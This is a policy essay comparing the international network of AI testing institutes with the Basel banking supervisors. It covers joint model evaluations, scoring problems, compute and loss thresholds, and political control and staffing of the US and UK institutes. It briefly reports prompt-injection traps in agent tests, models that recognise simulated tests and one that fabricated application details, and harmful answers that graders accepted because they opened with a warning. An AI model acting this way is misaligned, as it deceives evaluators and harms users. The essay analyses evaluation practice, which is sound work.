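The European arrangement suggests that regulators can combine informal cooperation with legal power. In 2025 most of the large American developers signed a code of practice that explains how to comply with the AI Act. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the part on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and satisfy the AI Office in some other way. The West German gentlemen's agreement on consolidation rested on a similar mix.

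The record also does not show that lacking legal powers helped. The US centre has voluntary agreements too, and Transformer found no vulnerabilities credited to it in the same safety documents. The UK institute has almost six times the US centre's funding and more than three times its staff, which is a more likely explanation for the difference than any legal difference.

### The Bank of England before 1979

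Supporters of the voluntary approach could cite the Bank of England, which still supervised banks mostly by custom when it led the Basel Committee. Its legal position was somewhat stronger than the UK institute's, but the two bodies differed more in what they could withhold. British banks needed the Bank's goodwill in a crisis, whereas a developer that ignores the UK institute loses only free testing by good engineers and some favourable publicity.

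The American government has more of the old Bank of England's informal power than the UK institute does. It can grant or refuse export licences, it buys AI services, and developers know that displeasing it hurts their business. They therefore find its requests hard to refuse even when no law requires them to comply. But the Bank of England's own officials examined the banks that needed its good opinion. In Washington, engineers at the US centre test the models, while the officials whom developers fear work elsewhere and can ignore the results.

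The British government could give its institute something similar without creating a new regulator, for example by buying AI services only from developers that allow full testing before release. This would cost little and not require Parliament to define a dangerous model. It is uncertain how much influence this would bring, because public contracts in Britain are a small part of these companies' business.

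Informal supervision in Britain was weakest outside the circle of established banks, and the AI institutes have a similar weakness. Their agreements cover companies that already take part in testing, but a Chinese developer of open-weight models, or a new company that wants to catch up quickly, has little reason to join. In the 1970s Parliament responded with a statute that covered every deposit-taker, but passed it more than five years after the 1973 banking crisis began.

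## 2024 to 2026: joint tests and the search for a common AI measure

An institute that can test a model, whether by law or by permission, still needs results that institutes in other countries can use. The Network started working on this problem before its first meeting. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists three joint testing exercises that members had published by November 2026 and records what each member did in them. The exercises mainly tried out testing methods, and none checked the safety of a new frontier model.

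| Exercise | Members | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore, with advice from others | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading, questions in 14 languages |
| First half of 2025 | Nine members, plus the US in part of the analysis | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages, hacking |
| July 2025 | Nine members, without the US | Four unnamed models, plus two as graders | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, hacking |

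### Three laboratories and one model

The pilot used public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One of them, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. But the model scored 89.9 per cent in Singapore's test, 94.8 in Britain's and 96.4 in the American one, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

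The teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different methods to extract the final number from the text. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2, which showed that its first score had partly reflected the software around the model.

The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage does not answer, to see whether a model invents an answer. This time the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. Britain gave basic instructions and scored the model at 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The United States wrote detailed instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning and got 82.7. No team had made a mistake, but if governments had agreed on a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed in the United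 States and failed in Britain and Singapore.

### Ten languages and two kinds of grader

In the next exercise, the members translated more than 6,000 prompts to test whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in Telugu or Kiswahili as in English. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Singapore ran all ten languages with the same software and grading guide. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reported that human graders found, on average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's.

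A third model had graded the same answers, and its grades differed from the humans' for 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu. They usually differed because the model tended to accept answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway.

Japan's detailed results show how much the choice of grader mattered. Of 400 answers from one model, the grading model rejected 41. Human graders rejected those 41 and another 40. The tested model therefore scored about 90 per cent with the grading model and 80 per cent with the human graders.

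National law also affected the grades. Canada's team, which handled Cantonese, pointed out that copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired in Canada in 2016, so a prompt meant to get the model to infringe it did not test for infringement there.

The exercise also had a hacking strand, in which Britain tested Mistral Large on a public benchmark called Cybench and on a set of tasks from France. The members agreed in advance to run ten attempts per task, with at most 100 messages per attempt and a fixed temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. This avoided the repair work that the pilot had needed. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warned against treating any of the results as a sign that a model was unsafe or fit for release.

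### Agents

The third exercise tested agents, meaning models that use tools and work through a task in several steps. In one strand, led by Singapore, agents received 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported average pass rates of about 46 per cent for a large closed model and 23 per cent for a smaller open one.

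These figures are hard to interpret because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or could not use the tools. In English, about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out. A pass rate of 46 per cent therefore does not mean that the agent acted harmfully in the other 54 per cent of cases. Automatic grading was also less reliable than before. One model's grades differed from those given by humans on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's differed on 23 to 41 per cent.

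In the hacking strand, the UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tried to find out which settings change a score. They started both open models with the same temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, the same programming tools and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, then varied one setting at a time.

The choice of benchmark affected scores the most. The better model solved about 68 per cent of the tasks in one set and 11 per cent in the other. A higher temperature cut that model's average score on the easier set by 39 per cent but hardly affected the other model. Doubling the token budget made almost no difference. Rewording the instructions lowered some raw success rates by about six percentage points, though the members' combined statistical analysis found no significant effect.

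In the pilot, by contrast, different instructions seem to have changed a score by more than nine points. The settings that matter apparently vary with the model and the test. Evaluators therefore cannot use a fixed factor to convert one laboratory's score into another's, although American insurance regulators plan to convert foreign capital requirements that way.

Some failures came from errors in the tasks rather than from the models. One task told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. Mistakes like this are easy to fix once somebody reads the transcripts, but they do not show up in an average.

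### Who could check the results

Adan and colleagues found that the institutes in charge of each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the agent tests, but Singapore ran them. Neither Kenya nor Canada is documented as having run a model in any of the three exercises. The reports may have left something out, or the two countries may have chosen other work, but this suggests that some members depend on other members' figures without being able to reproduce them. By contrast, a bank supervisor could use a calculator to work out a foreign bank's capital ratio from its accounts and the 1988 formula.

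The US centre did not put its name to the results of the third exercise, but it had written the version of Cybench used in the hacking strand.

### What the members agreed in San Diego

The members met in San Diego in December 2025 to look for common ground, and published eight points of consensus the following February. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the UK institute's summary, they agreed that evaluators should:

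1. decide what a test is for before running it
2. describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
3. choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its likely performance in ordinary use
4. check the results for errors
5. report each evaluation separately
6. write headline findings that non-specialists can follow
7. estimate uncertainty and make tests realistic
8. consider other languages and cultures.

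They left five questions open: whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability might cause harm, what evaluators should do first when money is short, which details are too dangerous to publish, how flexible a standard report should be, and how to test a complete product rather than just the model inside it.

The American announcement was more reserved than the British one. NIST, the agency that houses the US centre, called the consensus "preliminary" in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) and linked the centre's participation to voluntary standards and American values.

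The eight points are all hard to disagree with, which is probably why ten governments could accept them. But two institutes could follow all eight and still report different scores for the same model, as Britain and the United States did on the reading test.

### The guidance of July 2026

More practical advice came in July 2026, when the Network met in Seoul and released its first guidance document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. It is written for outside evaluators and binds nobody. Suppose an evaluator wants to follow it with a benchmark of 200 questions. The main steps are:

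1. Define the ability to be measured, and check that the questions really measure it.
2. Use a few questions to explore how the model behaves, and 70 to 80 per cent of the total to adjust prompts and settings.
3. Keep the remaining 20 to 30 per cent unseen, and base the reported score only on those.
4. Run each question several times and report the uncertainty.
5. If a model does the grading, have people check a sample of its grades.
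6. Keep full logs, with the exact model version, provider, code and settings.
7. Read transcripts for signs that the model cheated or recognised the test.

Keeping questions unseen stops an evaluator from tuning the prompts until the score looks impressive. It also makes the score less precise. For a score p (as a fraction) on n questions, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

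A score of 80 per cent on all 200 questions has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. The same score on 50 unseen questions has a margin of about 11 points, so two careful institutes that used different unseen questions could easily report 75 and 85 per cent. The guidance partly allows for this by calling its percentages a rule of thumb and saying that the absolute number of questions matters more.

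On comparability, the guidance recommends that graders apply the same criteria to every model but allows prompts to vary if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. This is sensible because a prompt that suits one model may hide another's ability. But the comparison then depends on evaluators having tried equally hard with each model, which is much harder to verify than identical settings.

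The document does not cover how to interpret results. It also leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, which are the tests a government would most want before deciding whether a model is dangerous. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) promises further work, particularly on agents. It also describes a French paper that advises evaluators to begin by asking what decision a result would inform and which results would change it, both of which are settled in advance for a capital ratio.

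### Why a score is unlike a capital ratio

Suppose two institutes give the same model 100 hacking tasks and allow ten attempts at each. The model always solves 40 of the tasks, never solves another 30, and has a one in five chance of solving each of the remaining 30 on any attempt. One institute reports the average over all attempts, and the other counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. For each task the model sometimes solves, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent.

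| Tasks | Average over attempts | Solved at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 40 that the model always solves | 40 | 40 |
| 30 that it solves one time in five | 6 | 27 |
| 30 that it never solves | 0 | 0 |
| Score out of 100 | 46 | 67 |

If the danger threshold were 50, the model would be below it in one country and above it in the other. Both scores are correct, but the average describes a user who tries once, while the higher score describes an attacker who can keep trying until something works. The gap is realistic, because in the easier hacking set of 2025 each model solved about half the tasks on some attempts but not others.

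Standardising the number of attempts would remove this difference, but other problems would remain. Questions and answers from a public benchmark can end up in the text that developers use to train the next model, which may then score well because it has memorised the answers. Evaluators can keep the questions secret, but then outsiders cannot check the test. The Basel Committee could publish its whole formula because a bank that had read it still needed enough capital to meet the requirement.

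Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In the English part of the agent exercise, Seah and colleagues found at least seven cases in which an agent seemed aware that its surroundings were simulated. One invented personal details for a false application and then advised using "such simulations responsibly". The July guidance calls for evaluators to report such remarks, but cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Banks sometimes adjust their balance sheets just before a reporting date, but they still have to hold the capital on that day.

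A low score is also ambiguous, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to bring it out. Poor testing therefore makes a model look safer than it is.

Finally, *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, like degrees Celsius. A rise from 40 to 50 per cent on a benchmark may be a much bigger or smaller change in ability than a rise from 80 to 90. Each extra dollar of bank capital can absorb a dollar of loss, but there is no known way to convert extra correct answers into an amount of harm, so a government cannot use the scale to determine a safe level.

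### Training compute and training loss

Governments already use one measure in law, the amount of computation used to train a model. The European threshold is 10^25 operations and the South Korean one is 10^26. Developers can estimate this amount before training starts, and it does not depend on the choice of prompts or graders.

Compute thresholds are hard to rely on because developers keep learning to get more capability from less compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed on 4 December that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models would fall below the South Korean threshold, but the statement does not show whether they also fall below the European one.

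A fixed threshold also becomes a less reliable guide to a model's abilities over time. If better methods cut the computation needed to train a model by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three. By the third year, a model with the same abilities would fall under both thresholds.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" models, so its strongest ones may well have used more. The disclosure therefore weakens the case for compute thresholds without destroying it. They remain a cheap way to decide which developers to examine, much as total assets pick out a large bank but do not show whether it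 is sound.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using training loss instead, along with other measurements. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so a lower figure is better. Developers would agree on limits and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but listed several drawbacks, including that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets rewards for doing well.

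oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives the figures. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. Each company also calculates loss with its own code, so only the trends are comparable. And a limit on loss could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks might be more dangerous. Banks responded to the 1988 risk weights in much the same way, by moving into whatever the formula undercounted.

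### Task length and general indices

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their abilities in an easily understood unit, human working time. Its researchers record how long skilled people take to complete a range of tasks, mostly in software, then estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a "time horizon" of four hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person four hours.

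The time horizon, meaning the length of task a model can complete, is probably the easiest of the candidate measures to explain to a legislator. But the result depends on which tasks the researchers choose, which people they time and what success rate they require. A model that finishes four-hour tasks half the time may manage only much shorter ones with 80 per cent reliability. And a long horizon in ordinary programming does not show whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

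Epoch AI, a research group, instead combines many benchmarks into a single index. It estimated the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro at about 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. Progress sped up in 2024 on both measures, but by 90 per cent on Epoch's index and 40 per cent on METR's. A later comparison, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four metrics. The measures are consistent enough to describe a trend but not to set a legal threshold, because a developer just above the threshold on one measure could be just below it on another.

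### Thresholds in company policies

Several developers have written policies that name abilities they would consider too dangerous without stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical training create and use biological or chemical weapons. One way to test for this is to have novices attempt a simulated version of the work, some with the model and some without, and compare how many succeed.

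These policies come closest to the capital ratio in one respect, because crossing a line is supposed to have consequences. They also concern harm, unlike compute and loss. But each company sets its own line, usually in words rather than numbers, tests its own models and can rewrite the policy. Suppose 10 of 100 novices succeed without a model and 25 of 100 succeed with it. A company could call this a modest rise of 15 percentage points, while a critic could say that the number of capable attackers had multiplied by two and a half. Governments would have to agree on how large an increase matters and how closely the simulation must resemble a real attack.

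### Would an imperfect number do?

People who want a common measure soon can point out that the capital ratio was also crude and negotiated, yet governments adopted it widely. For an agreement between governments, consistent calculation may matter more than accuracy. In the pilot's mathematics test, three laboratories removed most of their disagreement within weeks by sharing code, which shows that institutes can calculate a measure consistently, at least on an easy test.

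This argument is right about precision but understates how much supervisors in 1988 gained by starting from audited accounts. AI developers have nothing comparable. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators unusually deep access and let them publish their main conclusions about risk, but it redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Readers have to trust METR's judgement because they cannot check the figures behind it. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about the state of the science and the independence of outside evaluators.

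Developers have started to offer some of the missing figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research AI itself performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor these numbers. This would be a first step towards something like audited accounts, although for now a company is defining the measures by which others will judge it.

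AI tests also become outdated faster than financial rules. Basel's 8 per cent capital minimum has lasted for more than three decades, while GSM8K was already too easy to separate good models from each other when the Network used it in 2024. Each replacement test would require another debate over where to set the threshold. Insurance supervisors needed 30 years to agree on one capital standard, even though they could measure everything in money.

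The Network therefore seems unable to produce a single safety score for a whole model. A common test for one danger is more realistic, and hacking is probably the best candidate. A hacking task can have a definite answer, such as a hidden password, so software can grade it without a human or a second model. The members have already run such tests with common settings. Two institutes could each hold a secret set of tasks, test the same model independently, and replace the tasks every year. They would still have to negotiate the score at which a government should act, and neither the San Diego consensus nor the July guidance proposes such a score.

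## 2025 and 2026: political control, staff and professional culture in the institutes

A shared hacking test would be of little use if a government could stop its institute from reporting the result. The US centre and the UK institute both belong to ministries, and since 2025 American officials have shown how much control that can give a ministry. The table applies the four questions about independence to each body.

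| Question | US centre | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and dismisses the head? | The administration, at will | The government, under civil service rules |
| Who pays? | Congress, plus a loan from a federal technology fund | The government, from general spending |
| Who can give instructions? | The Commerce Department and, informally, the White House | Ministers |
| Who decides what it publishes? | White House officials halted its model reports in June 2026 | Usually the institute, though no law guarantees this |

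### Three heads since April

Elizabeth Kelly, the US centre's first director, left in February 2025, a few weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. In June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the centre's first change of name, acting under the president's direction, according to NIST (2025). According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), the centre was to pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still testing for safety and vulnerabilities.

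In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days later, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a Commerce official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary, and that the department expected to announce a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had taken charge of NIST three weeks earlier, became acting head. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre still had no permanent leader.

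A temporary appointment may explain Fall's departure, but not Burns's. The director has no fixed term, and no statute limits the reasons for dismissal. A Federal Reserve governor, by contrast, has a fourteen-year term, and Trump has so far failed to remove one.

The centre changed its name again in 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The new wording probably made little difference to the engineers' work.

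The centre's official duties matter more to the other members of the Network. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, they include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. Bank supervisors also brought national interests to Basel, and some stubbornly defended their own banks, but their official duties did not usually include resisting foreign rules.

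### The halt on published assessments

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the order that set up voluntary reviews of frontier models before release. It also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the agency that protects civilian networks to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The head of the NSA would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

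A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had directed the US centre to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. They included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre could still test models and work with other agencies. The instruction came as officials grew more worried that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

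That worry is a good reason to keep some details secret, since a report on how a model breaks into computers could help an attacker. But the centre could publish the model's score without describing the method, so the worry is a weaker reason to withhold whole reports.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter to the White House on 26 June. He supported the NSA's new role but asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers. He also valued the centre's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. ABC News reported that members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

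The halt may not cover everything. NIST's website lists the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after news of the halt. Officials may have made an exception, or the halt may apply only to American models. In the latter case, the public can read about the weaknesses of foreign competitors but not those of American developers, which the United States is best placed to examine. Foreign institutes would then have some reason to treat the centre's published work as trade promotion, even if the tests were sound.

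### Would working for the White House help?

In October, the administration was planning to move three of the US centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. The officials would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time Burns joined and left.

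In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so it is unclear how far the arrangement has gone.

Critics fear that political staff could change or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others reply that officials who work closer to the president could gain prominence and perhaps money. In June 2026, the centre's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision to restrict Anthropic's models, which supports the point about prominence. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department prompted the move.

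British experience also suggests that closeness to the head of government can help, because a tester who can talk to the prime minister has a better chance of influencing a decision than one who must send results up through a ministry. Until September 2026 Jade Leung was both chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The institute lists the backing of the prime minister's office among its resources.

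The argument about money is weaker, because Congress sets the US centre's basic budget. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act on 25 June. According to Transformer, some lawmakers wanted to authorise far more than the bill's $20 million, but a procedural rule stopped them. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million.

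Moving the centre's officials closer to the president also makes the halt on publication more worrying. If the centre's findings reach only the White House, political staff can quote the convenient ones and ignore the rest. An informal reporting line makes this selective use harder for Congress to investigate, because there may be no written instruction to request.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would give the centre a legal basis and commission a study of moving it out of NIST. A legal basis alone wouldn't make the centre's director independent. Even if Congress added a fixed term, the president might still be able to fire the director, because the Supreme Court ruled in June that presidents can fire the heads of most independent agencies.

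### What protects the UK institute

British ministers also control their institute's remit. When Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it in February 2025, he directed its work towards crime and national security. It would no longer study bias or freedom of speech. He did this without legislation, much as Lutnick did in Washington four months later.

The two governments differ mainly in how they treat staff. The UK institute's officials are civil servants, whom the government must appoint on merit under a 2010 law. A minister who disliked a developer would find it difficult to sack an official simply because they had worked there. Ministers can still reorganise the institute, reassign its leaders or cut its budget.

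The UK institute's findings have less protection, because no law gives it a right to publish and civil servants generally need permission to release official information. In practice it publishes a great deal, so a minister who ordered it to stop would attract attention, and some of its researchers might leave. These risks deter ministers from interfering, but only if they care about the institute's reputation.

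The AI Security Institute's letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in November 2026 is the best recent evidence of its candour. The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, told him that AI companies might soon have systems that could improve themselves without human involvement. According to The Straits Times, they wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". The institute posted the letter on its website the same day the prime minister's office published it.

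The warning was awkward for a government that had no plans for a law on frontier models, but it also supported Burnham's case for a G20 agreement. A harder test would be a finding that embarrassed ministers or a company they wanted to attract to Britain, but published examples of either are hard to find.

Parliament provides some outside scrutiny. In September Liam Byrne, the chairman of the Commons business committee, complained to de Zoete that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and had then offered a date when MPs were away. Byrne (2026) wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". The institute gave evidence on 13 October, on a panel with senior government officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons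 Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). By convention, British civil servants speak to such committees on behalf of their ministers, so MPs who question the institute's staff cannot count on hearing where the staff disagree with the government.

The Tony Blair Institute cites media reports that an earlier government intended to go further and use an AI bill to make the AI institute an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stressed in their November report that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. The two ideas are compatible, because an institute could be free to measure dangers and publish its findings while ministers remained responsible for deciding how to respond.

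### Independence elsewhere in the Network

The European Union's AI Office is better protected from national governments than the other institutes are, because it is part of the European Commission, which the EU treaties forbid to take instructions from them. Being part of the Commission also gives it more power than the other institutes. But it is not independent of the Commission's members, who are politicians and also want Europe's AI industry to grow.

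Singapore's institute has some distance from ministers because it works within a university, where researchers expect to publish, but it depends on public money. Japan's is part of a government agency that promotes information technology and therefore has an interest in wider use of AI. None of the three clearly passes all four parts of the independence test.

### Budgets and staff

Reports differ on how much better funded the UK institute is than the US centre. ABC News put the American budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British one, while Transformer found that the UK institute had almost six times the US centre's funding. Both ratios are roughly right. The UK institute puts its own budget at £66 million a year, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound.

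- Counting only the $10 million that Congress appropriates, the British budget is 8.8 times as large.
- The US centre also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years. Adding half of it brings the American figure to $15 million, and the ratio falls to 5.9.

The ratio would be even larger if it included computing power. The UK institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which its £66 million does not have to cover.

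The gap between the British and American institutes existed by October 2024. The American centre's budget was already $10 million, and it had around a dozen staff, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). Britain had by then committed about £100 million and hired dozens of researchers. The UK institute now has more than 100 technical staff. Transformer estimates that it has over three times as many people as the US centre, which suggests that the American staff has also grown, despite the flat appropriation.

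The other budgets are hard to compare because they cover different periods and kinds of work. Araujo and colleagues list €46.5 million to set up the EU's AI Office, C$50 million for Canada's institute, and about $37 million that Singapore provided in 2022 for the research centre that later became its institute. The amounts for Japan and France were unclear.

Money also affects an institute's independence from developers, because one that can't afford enough engineers and computers to check a company's results has to rely more on what the company tells it. The US centre has respected engineers, but few of them, and it is responsible for testing the products of some of the world's richest companies.

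### Where the staff come from

Most of the early Basel delegates had spent their careers in central banks or government offices, whereas many of the people who built the AI institutes had worked for AI developers.

| Person | Role at an institute | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Collin Burns | US director for four days in 2026 | Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | US head of AI safety | OpenAI |
| Geoffrey Irving | UK chief scientist | OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
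| Chris Summerfield | UK research director | Google DeepMind and Oxford University |
| Jade Leung | UK chief technology officer until September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Adam Beaumont | UK interim director from 2025 | GCHQ, a British intelligence agency |

The table exaggerates the pattern because it covers only senior people. The UK institute also recruits from universities and non-profit laboratories, and many of its policy and operations staff come from the prime minister's office and the security services. De Zoete, who was director by September 2026, had advised the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak on AI.

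The UK institute has had to change how the government hires. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes rigid promotion rules that frustrate technical staff and recruitment methods that can miss people with rare skills. Experts who have not lived in Britain for long may also be unable to get security clearance, and so cannot share what they know in classified meetings. The institute tried out "class approvals", a faster hiring route that still requires interviews and oversight.

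In 2025 the institute advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000, a high salary for the civil service but much less than a senior researcher could earn at a large developer, especially with shares. Cavanaugh and Camilleri nevertheless credit it with bringing top technical talent into government. Researchers may accept lower pay because they care about the work, or because the institute lets them study models from several competing companies. These reasons may keep people for a few years, but it is less clear that they will keep them for a whole career.

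### Where they go, and how long they stay

No one has had a long career at an AI safety institute, since the oldest ones date from November 2023, but their leaders have already changed often. The UK institute has had at least three people in charge, including an interim director. Jade Leung gave up her full-time posts in September 2026 for personal reasons. She became vice-chair of the institute and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

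Some people move from government to the developers. Kelly joined Anthropic after leaving the US institute. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, questioned a similar move by Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic but planned to remain chairman of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked how the government would keep commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. ARIA is separate from the UK institute, but the institute's staff could face the same conflict because they also learn developers' secrets.

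These individual cases do not show how common such moves are. Figures on how many testers leave, where they go and how long they stay would be much better evidence, but they are hard to find. An institute could publish them without naming anyone.

### Public officials or part of the research community?

The UK's AI Security Institute has contributed to a shared professional culture mainly through software. Its free toolkit, Inspect, lets evaluators write a test once, run it on many models and record the results in a common way. In June 2026 the institute released its Engineering Playbook, which published more of the code behind its evaluations. People who use the same tools can check each other's work more easily and tend to learn similar habits.

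But Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted these tools too. A developer, a charity and a government can all run the same test with Inspect. That is useful for science, but using the same tool does not make them a profession of supervisors.

The institutes have built some ties that involve only governments. The joint exercises brought officials together to argue about settings and grades, which was probably the best practical training the Network has provided. In 2026 Britain signed an agreement with the Australian institute and issued a joint statement with Germany. The American and British institutes said in 2024 that they would look into exchanging staff, but there is little public evidence that secondments have become routine.

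The UK AI Security Institute's ties to developers are at least as close. It grew out of a 2023 meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It has since signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind. In 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco, where it could recruit researchers and be near the American companies.

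The testers meet part of Haas's definition of an epistemic community. They share a concern about dangerous AI and, after the San Diego meeting, agree on much of what makes a test valid. They lack a common policy enterprise, because they have not agreed what a government should do when a model's test results are worrying. Many researchers at non-profits and at the developers share their beliefs and methods. On present evidence, the testers look more like the government members of that wider research community than a separate profession of officials.

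Institute staff who have built frontier models know where to look for weaknesses, and developers' engineers may talk more openly to former colleagues. Bank supervisors might have understood the risk models in Basel II better if more of them had built such models. Araujo and colleagues described the institutes' relationship with industry as productive, but also reported the criticism that it could affect the institutes' impartiality.

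A tester can favour a developer without being corrupt. Someone who hopes to work for a developer in two years may hesitate to call its new model dangerous, and someone who has just left one may share its assumptions about which risks matter. Testers may also be biased against developers, because some researchers join government after losing confidence in their employers. Having staff from several companies, as the UK institute does, probably reduces both biases.

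When Burns was removed, the White House was in conflict with Anthropic and apparently treated his time there as a reason to distrust him. Politicians can easily portray testers who come from a small group of rival developers as partisans of one company. A career central bank official was much less exposed to that accusation.

### Were the first central bankers any freer?

Several of the Basel Committee's founders answered to ministers, as the AI institutes do, so political control alone does not distinguish the two groups. The UK institute's position within government should therefore not prevent it from helping to found a club.

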